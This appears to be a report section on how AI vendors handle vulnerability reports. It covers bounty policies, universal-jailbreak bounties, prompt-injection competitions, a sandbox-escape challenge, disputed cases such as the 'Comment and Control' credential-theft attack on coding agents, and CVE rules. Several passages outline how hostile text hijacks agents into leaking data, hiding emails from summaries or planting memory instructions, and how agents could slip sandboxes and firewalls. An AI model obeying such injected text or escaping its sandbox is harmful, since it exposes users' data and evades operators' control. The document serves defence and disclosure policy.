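The wording of a report may affect whether a company accepts it. Piao and colleagues point out that companies are most likely to accept flaws defined by the security rule they break, and more likely to exclude those defined by a term such as "jailbreak" or an effect such as false output. If hidden text makes an agent leak a customer's mail, the researcher could describe the flaw as a prompt injection or unauthorised access to data. The second description seems more likely to be accepted, and it fits Microsoft's practice of grading injections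 by their result.

Only 33 bounty programmes published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty offered the same rewards as for other flaws, nine offered more and four offered less. The nine often classed their AI products as core assets, which earn higher rewards, but none offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional flaw. These are advertised rewards, and the study has no data on what the companies paid.

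### Proactive, silent and restrictive companies

Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 companies into three profiles, each with smaller groups:

| Profile | Group | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive (46) | Gives detailed rules for AI flaws | 9 |
| | Lists AI products or flaws under its ordinary rules | 29 |
| | Takes AI reports through a separate, unpaid channel | 8 |
| Silent (115) | Does not mention AI in its policy | 66 |
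| | Does not mention AI, but uses a platform whose report form does | 49 |
| Restrictive (103) | Has no reporting channel | 96 |
| | Explicitly refuses AI reports | 7 |

The nine companies with detailed rules include Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and the travel companies Priceline and Skyscanner. Skyscanner gives researchers a sample query for testing its AI for bias. Amazon, Apple and Nvidia are in the second group, whose members mostly list products or flaws without explaining them. OpenAI and GitHub are among the eight with a separate channel.

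The "restrictive" label is misleading for most of the companies it covers. Only seven, less than 3% of the sample, said they would not accept AI reports, and one of them, Nubank, said this was temporary. The other 96 had no channel for any report, which may reflect a lack of staff or experience more than a view about AI.

The study found 48 companies that mentioned AI, but the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refused AI reports add up to 53. The paper does not explain the difference, so the profile counts could be off by a few companies.

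A larger problem is that a policy doesn't show how a company treats the reports it receives. The policy for the coding tool Cursor didn't mention AI, yet the vendor patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. GitHub paid for Guan's report on its Copilot agent, although the survey had listed GitHub among the companies that accept AI reports without paying for them. Guan's attack stole credentials, so GitHub may have treated it as a conventional security flaw.

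A company can also have a reporting channel and ignore the reports it receives. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers warned several companies that invisible changes to a text could manipulate their language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time. Measuring how companies handle reports would require following many reports from submission to repair, which Piao and colleagues did not attempt.

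### Comparison with public incidents

The researchers also tested whether companies accept reports about the problems that reach the public. They started with the 1,130 incidents in the AI Incident Database in December 2024 and kept the 320 that involved companies whose policies mention AI. They used the database's labels, which follow a list of AI risks developed at MIT.

Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these incidents and misinformation for 15%, so 41% concerned content. Only 5% of the 264 companies accepted reports of such problems. According to the paper's summary, most incidents concern content, but content is the largest group in its figures and accounts for less than half of incidents. Another passage gives 47% for toxic content and false information.

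Piao and colleagues matched 29% of the incidents to the technical flaws that policies usually cover. This figure combines security weaknesses and attacks with "lack of capability or robustness", a category that includes systems that work badly. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the whole database, puts the overwhelming majority of system failures in that category. System failures made up 25% of the incidents in the Edinburgh study, so if the same pattern holds there, security weaknesses and attacks probably accounted for less than a tenth of the total.

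The companies may still be paying for the right flaws. Public records are more likely to include problems that are easy to notice, such as an offensive answer. Bounties are also meant to find flaws before criminals do, so a successful programme would reduce the number of security incidents in the database. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track content problems through separate reporting channels and by monitoring how people use their products. They don't argue that bounties should cover these problems.

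The incident data are also old. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that the database recorded more incidents in the ten months to October 2025 than in all of 2024. The kinds of incident may have changed too. The MIT AI Risk Repository later classified the full database and found that malicious use was the largest category, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Part of the difference could come from the sample, because the Edinburgh study included only incidents linked to certain companies. The repository also uses a language model to classify incidents and warns that some labels may be wrong.

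None of these figures measures how many incidents involved agents. Kumar and colleagues note that general databases do not consistently record whether an agent acted, what tools it had or how an attack began. Their own registry records these details but leaves out most problems that involve only text. Of its 487 records, 285 come from vulnerability disclosures or researchers' demonstrations, and only five of those 285 involved actual harm. Technical flaws therefore dominate the registry, while content problems dominate the other collection, largely because their editors chose different kinds of event.

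### Comparison with academic research

To compare the policies and incidents with research, the team classified 260 papers on AI security and safety published at four leading computer security conferences between 2020 and 2024. More than half dealt with technical attacks on models, such as poisoning and model extraction. In this respect, the research resembles the companies' policies more than the public incidents, partly because security conferences mainly publish technical work. The researchers acknowledge that studies of discrimination or psychological harm may appear elsewhere.

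Piao and colleagues also conclude that companies were slow to respond to research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023, seven years later. Companies could have accepted these reports earlier under their general rules, so they may have dealt with the flaw before their policies named it.

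The delay was much shorter for flaws in language models, but one of the dates behind that finding is doubtful. According to the study, the software company Asana accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020 (one passage gives March, another June), but the term dates from 2022. The researchers may have used the date of the policy page instead of the date when Asana added prompt injection to it.

The recent growth is clearer, with seven companies changing their rules on AI in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025.

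### Changes since August 2025

The survey predates Google's separate programme for AI flaws, HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research and Microsoft's temporary bounty for the workplace version of Copilot.

The survey also predates the safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026. That programme pays for some AI reports, so OpenAI would no longer belong in the group of vendors that accept them only through an unpaid channel.

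These changes would not raise the share of companies whose policies mention AI, because those of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already did in 2025. Any increase would have to come from the 216 companies whose policies did not, and nobody has published a comparable count since.

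## Private jailbreak bounties and public attack competitions

Some vendors test how well their products withstand attacks by paying invited researchers to try to break a single safeguard. Several also sponsor open competitions, in which anyone can attack an agent and the organisers count the attempts. Disclosure policies set out which reports a company will accept, but they don't measure resistance to attack.

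### Why vendors pay for jailbreaks separately

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their standing programmes but run separate bounties for the most dangerous jailbreaks. OpenAI describes its jailbreak bounties as private campaigns, each focused on a particular type of harm.

If a vendor's standing programme accepted jailbreaks, reviewers would have to judge a huge variety of prompts, many of them harmless. A separate bounty narrows the task. The vendor chooses a model or filter to test, writes a list of harmful questions in advance, and offers the full reward only for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different questions. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for example, one prompt had to make the model answer all ten questions, starting from a new chat, which a reviewer can check quickly. Reviewers must still judge the answers, which may be vague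 or wrong, so Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays on a sliding scale, according to how detailed and accurate the answers are.

Both companies choose who takes part. Anthropic has said that invitations let it respond to submissions promptly. Safety is probably another reason, since a successful test can produce information about biological weapons. OpenAI looks for people with experience in security, chemical and biological risk, or red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

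Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's rules, they may say the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed. They must keep the questions and the details of the safeguards secret. This is much stricter than coordinated disclosure. The secrecy keeps working jailbreaks away from people who would misuse them, but the public may hear of a failure only if the vendor chooses to report it.

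### Targets and rewards since 2024

In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cybersecurity (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). Participants tested a safeguard that the company had not yet released. In the next round, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for breaking an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that follow a written list of principles about what a model may discuss. That round ended on 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4.

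OpenAI's campaigns focus on biology. After the ChatGPT agent round, OpenAI ran a similar one for GPT-5 and added the condition that the jailbreak must not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that condition but cut the number of questions from ten to five.

| Round | What participants attacked | Subject of the questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | An unreleased safeguard | Weapons and cybersecurity | $15,000 |
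| Anthropic, to May 2025 | Classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, rules of March 2026 | Classifiers on its latest model | Biological threats | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, from July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 round | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, from April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop program | Biology | $25,000, later $50,000 |
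| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Biology | $50,000 |

Both companies have replaced separate rounds with continuous programmes. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its latest model with the current classifiers, so they can look for new weaknesses after each update. OpenAI (2026) made its programme permanent and doubled the reward in July.

OpenAI gave no reason for the increase. Universal jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or the company may have wanted more people to look for them, so the size of the reward is poor evidence of how strong the safeguards are.

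The payment rules also affect what researchers can be expected to find. In the ChatGPT agent round, OpenAI offered $25,000 only for the first universal jailbreak, so a researcher who found a different one later could get only a smaller, discretionary award. Anthropic currently offers a reward for each new universal jailbreak, which gives researchers a reason to keep looking after someone else has succeeded.

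ChatGPT agent and Codex can both act through tools, but these rounds tested whether they would provide forbidden information, not whether a stranger could hijack them. Companies also publish these announcements to invite participants before testing is over, so they include the reward for success but not whether anyone succeeded.

### Competitions that count attempts

Open competitions cover hijacking and produce figures that outsiders can examine. Gray Swan, which runs contests in attacking AI systems, held one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the results, describes 44 simulated workplaces, such as a clinic's assistant with access to patient records. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and attacked agents without knowing which model each one used.

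An attack succeeded if the agent broke the rules of its scenario, for instance by leaking confidential data, taking a forbidden action or producing prohibited content. Automated judges made the first decision, and government experts could review appeals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants attacked every model successfully on every type of behaviour tested. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

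A successor contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covered only indirect injection and set a stricter test. Most attacks had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attack has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a second judge scored the reply.

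Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest used a single simulated mail assistant. An attack fully succeeded only if the assistant received the attacker's email, the defence failed to detect it, and the assistant sent a message with the right contents to the right address (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). At most levels that message contained one harmless word, but at the hardest level it had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

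| | Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Indirect-injection successor | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 | 2 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 | 4 levels of one mail assistant |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 | 839 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 | 461,640 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 | About 3,000 different prompts |

Success rates are not comparable between contests. In the 2025 contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, which is 3.4%. The paper gives an average rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, and a session could probably include several attempts. In LLMail-Inject, about 29,000 different prompts made the assistant send the message, but only about a tenth of those also got past the defence.

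### What the counts add

A competition records failed attempts as well as successful ones, whereas a single report such as the one on EchoLeak does not. Its participants also attack many systems under the same rules, so Dziemian and colleagues could compare models directly. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Claude in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results and Gemini in all 37.

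Unequal effort by attackers doesn't seem to explain the difference. The organisers hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the ranking stayed largely the same throughout. However, the organisers switched off extended reasoning in most models, including Claude Opus 4.5 but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers who use that feature might see different results.

The researchers also tried attacks that had succeeded on one model against the others. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the contest, while those that had broken the Qwen model never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One participant's set of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A vendor that receives a single report about its own product would struggle to discover that other companies' products share the weakness.

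In LLMail-Inject, text classifiers caught 60% to 68% of the malicious emails, while a language model that judged each email caught 99.4%. Attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to get past the language model. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest against Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. It failed 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% on older tests with standard attacks. A good score against a fixed list of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model resists attackers who adapt.

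### What the rates don't measure

The 0.5% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 includes every participant's failed experiments, so it is not the chance that the next hostile email will succeed. A criminal would try to send only the attack that worked best. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks succeeded again at least half the time against the Claude and GPT models.

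Other features of the contest made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could read the conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and knew that the agent would process their text. An outsider who emails a company's assistant has none of these advantages. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper limit on the danger from a single message. The results are more useful for ranking models than for estimating a company's risk.

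Prizes also influence what participants try. The 2025 contest rewarded people for how many attacks succeeded and how quickly they found them, which encouraged them to reuse a method that already worked. A data thief cares more about the value of the data than about the number of agents compromised. The organisers also chose the scenarios, and several vendors whose models were tested sponsored the contest or helped design it.

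The results also go out of date quickly. LLMail-Inject's participants attacked GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, both small models that were old by 2026. Microsoft strengthened the defences for a second phase and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. That phase produced fewer successes, but it had a quarter as many attempts and omitted two of the four levels, so the number of successes can't show how much the new defences helped.

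Repeating a competition is a better solution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the indirect-injection contest up to August 2026. Gray Swan has also run a three-week public bounty on production agents, including the software around the model. These targets should be closer to what customers use.

### When a bounty finds nothing

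A bounty that ends without a valid report may mean that the safeguard is strong, or only that few people tried to break it. The contest results show how easily a small number of attempts could miss a weakness. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that 100 independent attempts all fail, but a less than 1% chance that 1,000 do. A vendor that says nobody broke its safeguard should also publish how many people took part, how long they spent and how many attempts they made.

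Another reason for caution is that successful attacks in the indirect-injection contest rose almost in proportion to attempts on all the models, so attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas by the end.

Even an expert's failure to exploit a system is weak evidence that the system is secure. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own in Berlin in May 2026, a researcher could not get an attack on OpenAI's Codex working in the time allowed, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Security Point Break (2026) reports that contestants exploited Codex three times during the event, each time in a different way.

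A researcher may also find a flaw and not report it, for example because the reward is too low or the secrecy terms are unacceptable. In a jailbreak bounty, the flaw may not fit the rules. A prompt that makes a model answer eight of ten questions could be dangerous, but it would not count as a universal jailbreak under OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI would decide whether to pay a partial reward.

### Vercel's sandbox challenge

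Vercel, a cloud company, offers a sandbox in which customers can run untrusted code, including code written by agents. After a summer in which agents under test had reached other organisations' systems, the company invited researchers to try to break out of the sandbox between 18 August and 1 September 2026. It set aside up to $1 million for rewards, with a maximum of $50,000 per report (Vercel, 2026).

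The sandbox has two main barriers. Each customer's code runs in its own small virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate the code from the physical server and other customers. A firewall outside that machine controls which internet addresses the code can reach. Researchers could earn money by demonstrating a working attack that got past either barrier. The highest reward was for a flaw that would let an attacker read or change another customer's data.

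Earlier tests had given some reason for confidence in the sandbox. Vercel's chief technology officer had set an AI model without safeguards to attack it, and the model did not escape. *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Antipov, 2026) describes a separate experiment in September in which an AI agent found ways out of other virtual machines but could not complete an escape from Firecracker, the software that runs Vercel's virtual machines.

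In early October, Vercel confirmed that an independent researcher, Paulos Yibelo, had succeeded. He had found a previously unknown flaw in KVM, a part of Linux that much of the cloud industry uses to run virtual machines, and could use it to take full control of the physical server. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that he received the maximum of $50,000. The flaw then had no CVE, and nobody had publicly confirmed an attack that used it. Antipov cautions that the payment doesn't prove Yibelo reached real customers' data, and that it was still unclear which versions of KVM were affected.

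Some security specialists thought the reward was too low for a flaw that could affect so many companies. Google had paid another researcher $250,000 for a different KVM escape. Vercel's technology chief suggested a shared fund for flaws that affect the whole industry. This would help because a single company has little reason to pay to protect all the others.

On 12 October the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in the sandbox's other barrier, its firewall. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent could use the flaw to send data to addresses its operator had not approved. Vercel's challenge, which had closed six weeks earlier, had offered money for ways past the firewall as well.

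## Disputed reports, and what the public is told

Vercel publicly confirmed that Yibelo had escaped from its sandbox. With other reports about agents, the vendor and the researcher disagree about whether there is a flaw at all, or the vendor pays the researcher and fixes the flaw but never announces it.

### How three vendors handled the same attack

The best-documented case is "Comment and Control", Aonan Guan's method of using text on GitHub to make a coding agent publish a project's credentials.

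Guan reported the vulnerability to Anthropic through HackerOne in October 2025. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, describes how Guan first got the agent to run a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether he could also steal access tokens or an Anthropic API key, and he showed that he could. In November the company raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. It also warned in its documentation that people should use the agent only on pull requests they trust, and advised maintainers to approve outside contributions before any automated job runs.

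The payment looks very small for a flaw that Anthropic rated critical. It matches the company's current reward for reports that lead to a documentation change, but the current reward rules date from May 2026, and Anthropic also changed the agent's code.

Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then tested the other two agents. Google accepted their report and credited five people. The Next Web describes the amount Google paid as undisclosed, but Guan's account, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), gives it as $1,337.

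GitHub at first closed the report as "Informative", telling Guan that the problem was already known, posed no significant security risk, and could not be reproduced by staff. Guan then reverse-engineered the Copilot agent's code. He found the filter that removes credentials from the agent's commands and its list of what to remove, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It still called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation", but said the report had prompted useful internal discussions.

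Guan published the attack in April 2026. None of the companies had issued an advisory or a CVE, and none answered Lyons's questions, so this account of their position relies on their documentation and what they told Guan. Guan said he knew that some users had pinned a vulnerable version, so their projects will keep using it until someone changes the setting. Those users might never learn that they were exposed, and might struggle to notice an attack. Lyons reports that an attacker could afterwards restore a harmless title, close the pull request and delete the agent's comment.

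Anthropic can fairly say that it gave the public some notice, since the warning is in the documentation. However, a maintainer who installed the agent months earlier has little reason to read the documentation again.

The weakness extends beyond the agents Guan tested. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has reported that another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose the secrets of automated jobs when it processes untrusted text.

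### Reports that vendors declined

In early 2026 the cybersecurity engineer John Russell publicly described four problems in Microsoft Copilot. According to TecnetOne, an IT security company, he used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose the system prompt. The security blog HackingPassion adds that he got past file upload restrictions by encoding a file, and ran commands in Copilot's sandbox. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

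That decision follows from Microsoft's published rules, which exclude system prompt leaks and injections that affect only the attacker. A user who runs commands in Copilot's isolated environment has not necessarily reached anyone else's data. If Microsoft paid for such reports, its engineers would spend time on behaviour that harms nobody and might take longer to address attacks on other people's mail.

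The best argument for Russell's position is that small weaknesses can combine into a serious attack. CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain* describes three bugs that were not very worrying individually but together let an attacker steal data. Microsoft classed the chain as critical. One of the later ReLeak attacks also ran code in Copilot's isolated environment and used it to send data out. Both cases suggest that a vendor should keep a record of closed reports and review them when the product changes, though neither proves that Russell's findings were dangerous.

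Anthropic gave a different reason for not paying the researchers who made Claude spell out a user's personal details by opening links one letter at a time. Willison reports that the company said it had already identified the problem internally. A vendor needs some such rule, or it would pay outsiders for work its own staff had done. But the researchers had no way to check the claim, and customers don't know how long Anthropic had known about the weakness. A company could settle most such disputes by giving the researcher the date of its internal record.

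In other cases the vendor accepts the researcher's description but says the product is meant to work that way. Google gave XM Cyber this answer about Vertex AI. Anthropic and Microsoft made a related argument about trusted projects when they declined Forever Security's reports on their coding tools.

### Who is responsible for an approved action

An agent can do useful work only if somebody lets it read files, run commands or send messages. Vendors argue that the person who grants a permission is responsible for its ordinary consequences. If every harmful use of a granted permission counted as a product flaw, vendors would have to remove features that customers want.

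The CVE Program largely supports this view when a user has changed a setting. Under its rules, organisations should not treat a change as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it and its effects are well documented or commonly understood. Anthropic's position on Claude Code's mode for editing files without asking fits this rule if users can easily learn that other programs may run the edited files.

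Organisations should normally treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or produces security behaviour that is surprising or poorly documented. They may make an exception if the default's effects are widely known and consistently documented.

The trust request in coding tools falls between these categories. The developer makes a choice, but Forever describes it as unavoidable. Someone who agrees to trust a project folder also probably doesn't expect a page in that folder to read files from anywhere on the disk. The folder checks in VS Code and Claude Desktop suggest that their developers didn't expect this either.

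An approval should therefore cover only what the person could reasonably have understood from the request. The person who assigned Guan's issue to Copilot could not see the hostile instructions, so they approved only the visible task.

### Whether prompt injection deserves a CVE

A CVE normally lists the affected product and the version customers should install. The security company Zafran points out that these are hard to specify when an agent follows hostile text, because the fault may lie in the model, the retrieval system, the tools or the customer's setup.

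NVIDIA is also reluctant to assign CVEs to models. It sees one possible exception, a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because the altered weights are a distinct object that people can track.

This argument is strong for the general weakness that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. A CVE for that weakness would apply to almost every agent, and customers would have no fix to install. The argument is weaker when a product gives a hijacked model more access than its task requires, because the vendor can limit that access and customers can check whether they have the version with the limit.

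Vendors have assigned CVEs to flaws that depend on prompt injection. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison lists one from August 2025 in which hostile text made GitHub Copilot edit a configuration file, which let the attacker run code on the developer's computer.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Steal an employee's mail and files | CVE-2025-32711 |
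| SearchLeak in Microsoft Copilot | Steal mail and files after one click | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Configuration-file attack on GitHub Copilot | Run code on a developer's computer | CVE-2025-53773 |
| Chat assistant in OpsTree REMS | Read the hidden system prompt | CVE-2026-126767 |
| Comment and Control | Steal a project's keys and tokens | None when Guan published |

The entry for OpsTree REMS comes from *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page where CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links types of weakness to known vulnerabilities. The entry describes how a logged-in user could get the assistant to reveal its system prompt. Microsoft considers such reports out of scope, so whether a flaw gets a vulnerability number depends partly on who decides.

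The same page links 29 vulnerabilities to the weakness type for prompt injection. The true number is probably higher, because whoever writes an entry may instead classify the flaw by its result, such as command execution.

Anthropic also publishes advisories for some flaws. The security firm Expel tracks 50 CVEs associated with Claude, and Anthropic has published advisories for two of the first three on Expel's list. In one, Anthropic tells users of Claude Code to install version 1.0.111 to prevent an attacker from running commands. These entries show that vendors can use the ordinary system of CVEs and advisories when they choose to. The Next Web attributes the silence over Guan's attack to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in agents, which may explain some hesitation.

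### The CVE Program's position

In October 2025, the CVE Program's AI working group presented a draft playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive a CVE, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group said that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. Board members asked for precise guidance on how to distinguish a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit.

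The CVE programme's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, do not exempt AI products or cloud services. Under these rules, the lack of a fix is not a reason to withhold a CVE number. If an organisation cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning a number so that people can identify and discuss the problem.

Some of the CVE Program's rules help to distinguish between kinds of injection flaw. The program generally does not count a bypass of imperfect detection as a vulnerability, but it makes an exception for a specific flaw in how a developer built the protection. Rewording an email to fool a classifier probably falls under the general rule. The flaw in GitHub's credential filter fits the exception better, because the filter left the same credentials readable in other processes.

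Another rule covers products that inherit a weakness from the technology they use. Each product that fails to use the technology securely gets its own CVE, unless there is no secure way to use it, in which case a single CVE covers them all. The rule does not mention agents, but it applies well to the disagreement over them. Guan recommends giving an agent only the tools and credentials it needs, which implies that a secure design exists and that Anthropic, Google and GitHub would each need a CVE. Someone who believes that no agent can safely read untrusted text would have to argue for one CVE for all affected products.

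A public flaw can also get a CVE number without the vendor's agreement. If the supervising body reviewing a refusal finds a vulnerability, it must direct another organisation to assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. MITRE, the programme's secretariat, accepts requests directly from a researcher when the supplier does not assign its own CVEs and is unwilling to ask for one. A vendor that disagrees with an entry can dispute it, and the public record may then carry a "disputed" label with an explanation. In the case of Comment and Control, the vendors chose not to publish, but an outsider could have tried to get the flaw into the catalogue. Neither Guan nor Lyons mentions such a request.

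More organisations now assign CVEs for AI. The software company MCPProxy's *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* (2026) describes a new authority, CSAI, that deals only with AI. MCPProxy counts about thirty CVEs related to the Model Context Protocol in the first quarter of 2026, most of them assigned by general-purpose authorities. A specialist authority may recognise a flaw in a connector more quickly, though MCPProxy has a commercial interest in the subject.

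Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also received temporary authority to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software. Participants must still follow the ordinary rules, according to the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. The pilot should help the companies publish flaws in other people's products, but it does not determine how they handle reports about their own agents.

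### Whether a silent repair needs an advisory

When a vendor repairs a hosted agent, every customer gets the repair at once, so an advisory could alarm people who have nothing to install. It could also help attackers, because a repair to an agent often closes one route and leaves the underlying weakness in place. These are good reasons to delay an advisory until the repair is finished, but weaker reasons never to publish one. Microsoft publicly registered the EchoLeak vulnerability after repairing it on its own servers.

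Even when customers have nothing to install, a company whose agent was exposed may need to search its logs, replace credentials or warn the people whose data it held. The owner of a stolen GitHub token has to replace it whether the attacker used prompt injection or a conventional bug. The Next Web points out that the attacker can do the same damage in either case.

In the CoSnitch attack on Copilot, a web page could plant instructions in the assistant's long-term memory. Varonis warned that the instructions would survive a password change, the end of a session and the re-enrolment of a device. TechRadar reports that Microsoft learned of CoSnitch in December 2025, but Varonis did not disclose it until August 2026. If an attacker had used it in the meantime, the planted instructions might have remained in a victim's assistant after the fix, unless Microsoft also removed them. Without a notice,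 the victim would have had no reason to check the assistant's memory.

The CVE rules recommend but do not require that an organisation disclose a vulnerability and assign it a number if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor has to act or assess the risk. The case for an advisory on Comment and Control is strongest for the Anthropic and Google agents, because projects pinned to an old version do not receive the fix automatically. GitHub runs its Copilot agent on its own infrastructure, so customers would mainly need a warning to check for stolen credentials.

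An organisation also must not assign a CVE to a flaw it intends to keep secret, unless the flaw is already public or likely to become so. Silent repairs therefore usually leave no entry in the CVE catalogue, and nobody can use it to estimate how many there have been.

Even a published CVE doesn't reach everyone. Expel found that scanning technology covered only 22 (44%) of the 50 CVEs it associates with Claude. A customer who relies on a scanner could miss the other 28, so vendors may also need to notify affected customers directly.

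Researchers can publish their findings themselves, but a bounty programme's rules may delay them. Anthropic says it fully supports the right to disclose, but asks researchers to reveal nothing to the public or a third party until it gives written permission. Its policy sets no deadline for giving that permission. A researcher who publishes without it could lose the protection of the company's safe harbour, which covers only disclosure that follows the policy.

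### FLARE-AI: one form for several recipients

Guan had to deal with each vendor separately. Researchers from universities, companies and security organisations have built a reporting system called FLARE-AI to reduce this work (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). They began by comparing 12 existing ways to report an AI flaw or incident, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

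The existing forms differ widely. OpenAI's bug bounty form has seven fields, while the form from ATLAS, MITRE's AI threat project, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Most forms ask for the model's name but not for everything an engineer needs to reproduce the problem, such as the version and whether the person used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. The researchers also found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

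FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the person reporting it to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, it selects further questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

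The system then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. The reporter can download it or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI suggests the organisations likely to be affected.

This could have saved Guan some effort once he knew that his attack worked on several agents. It could also have brought in a neutral coordinator, such as the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which might have compared the vendors' replies and asked why none had published an advisory. But sending a coordinator a report on an Anthropic product before the company agrees seems to break Anthropic's disclosure rule. Vendors would need to make an exception to such rules for the system to work as its designers intend.

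The public will learn little from FLARE-AI alone. It does not store reports centrally, so it won't produce a count of all the flaws people have found, and each recipient still decides whether to accept, fix or publish a flaw. Storing reports centrally would be risky, though, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers test early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

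### Google's automatic publication of reports

Google is changing what happens after a vendor has accepted a report. In Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company announced that it would automatically publish some of the reports it rewards. A report must meet all of these conditions:

- The researcher submitted it on or after 1 December 2026.
- It earned at least $10,000 from the Google and Alphabet bounty programme.
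- At least 30 days have passed since Google fixed the flaw, and at least seven since it issued the reward and notified the researcher.
- It was not part of a special event or grant, which may involve unreleased products.

If Google fixes a flaw on 10 January and issues the reward on 20 February, for example, it could publish the report on 27 February at the earliest. Researchers can remain anonymous and propose edits, and Google also edits the reports to protect privacy. It expects to publish the first reports in early 2027.

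Published reports would show how researchers demonstrated serious flaws and how much Google paid for each. Other researchers could learn from the reports, and outsiders could check whether Google rewards similar flaws consistently.

They will reveal much less about disputed cases. A report that Google declines earns nothing, so it will stay private unless the researcher publishes it. Guan's report, which earned $1,337, would also have fallen far below the threshold. A flaw that Google cannot fix will never meet the 30-day condition, so that condition could exclude some of the most persistent weaknesses in agents.

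Some reports on agents could still qualify for publication, since Google's highest rewards for attacks on its AI products exceed $10,000. It is unclear whether rewards from its separate AI programme count, because the announcement refers only to the Google and Alphabet programme. A published bounty report also doesn't replace an advisory, because it describes what a researcher did but doesn't have to cover whether customers were exposed or what they should check.

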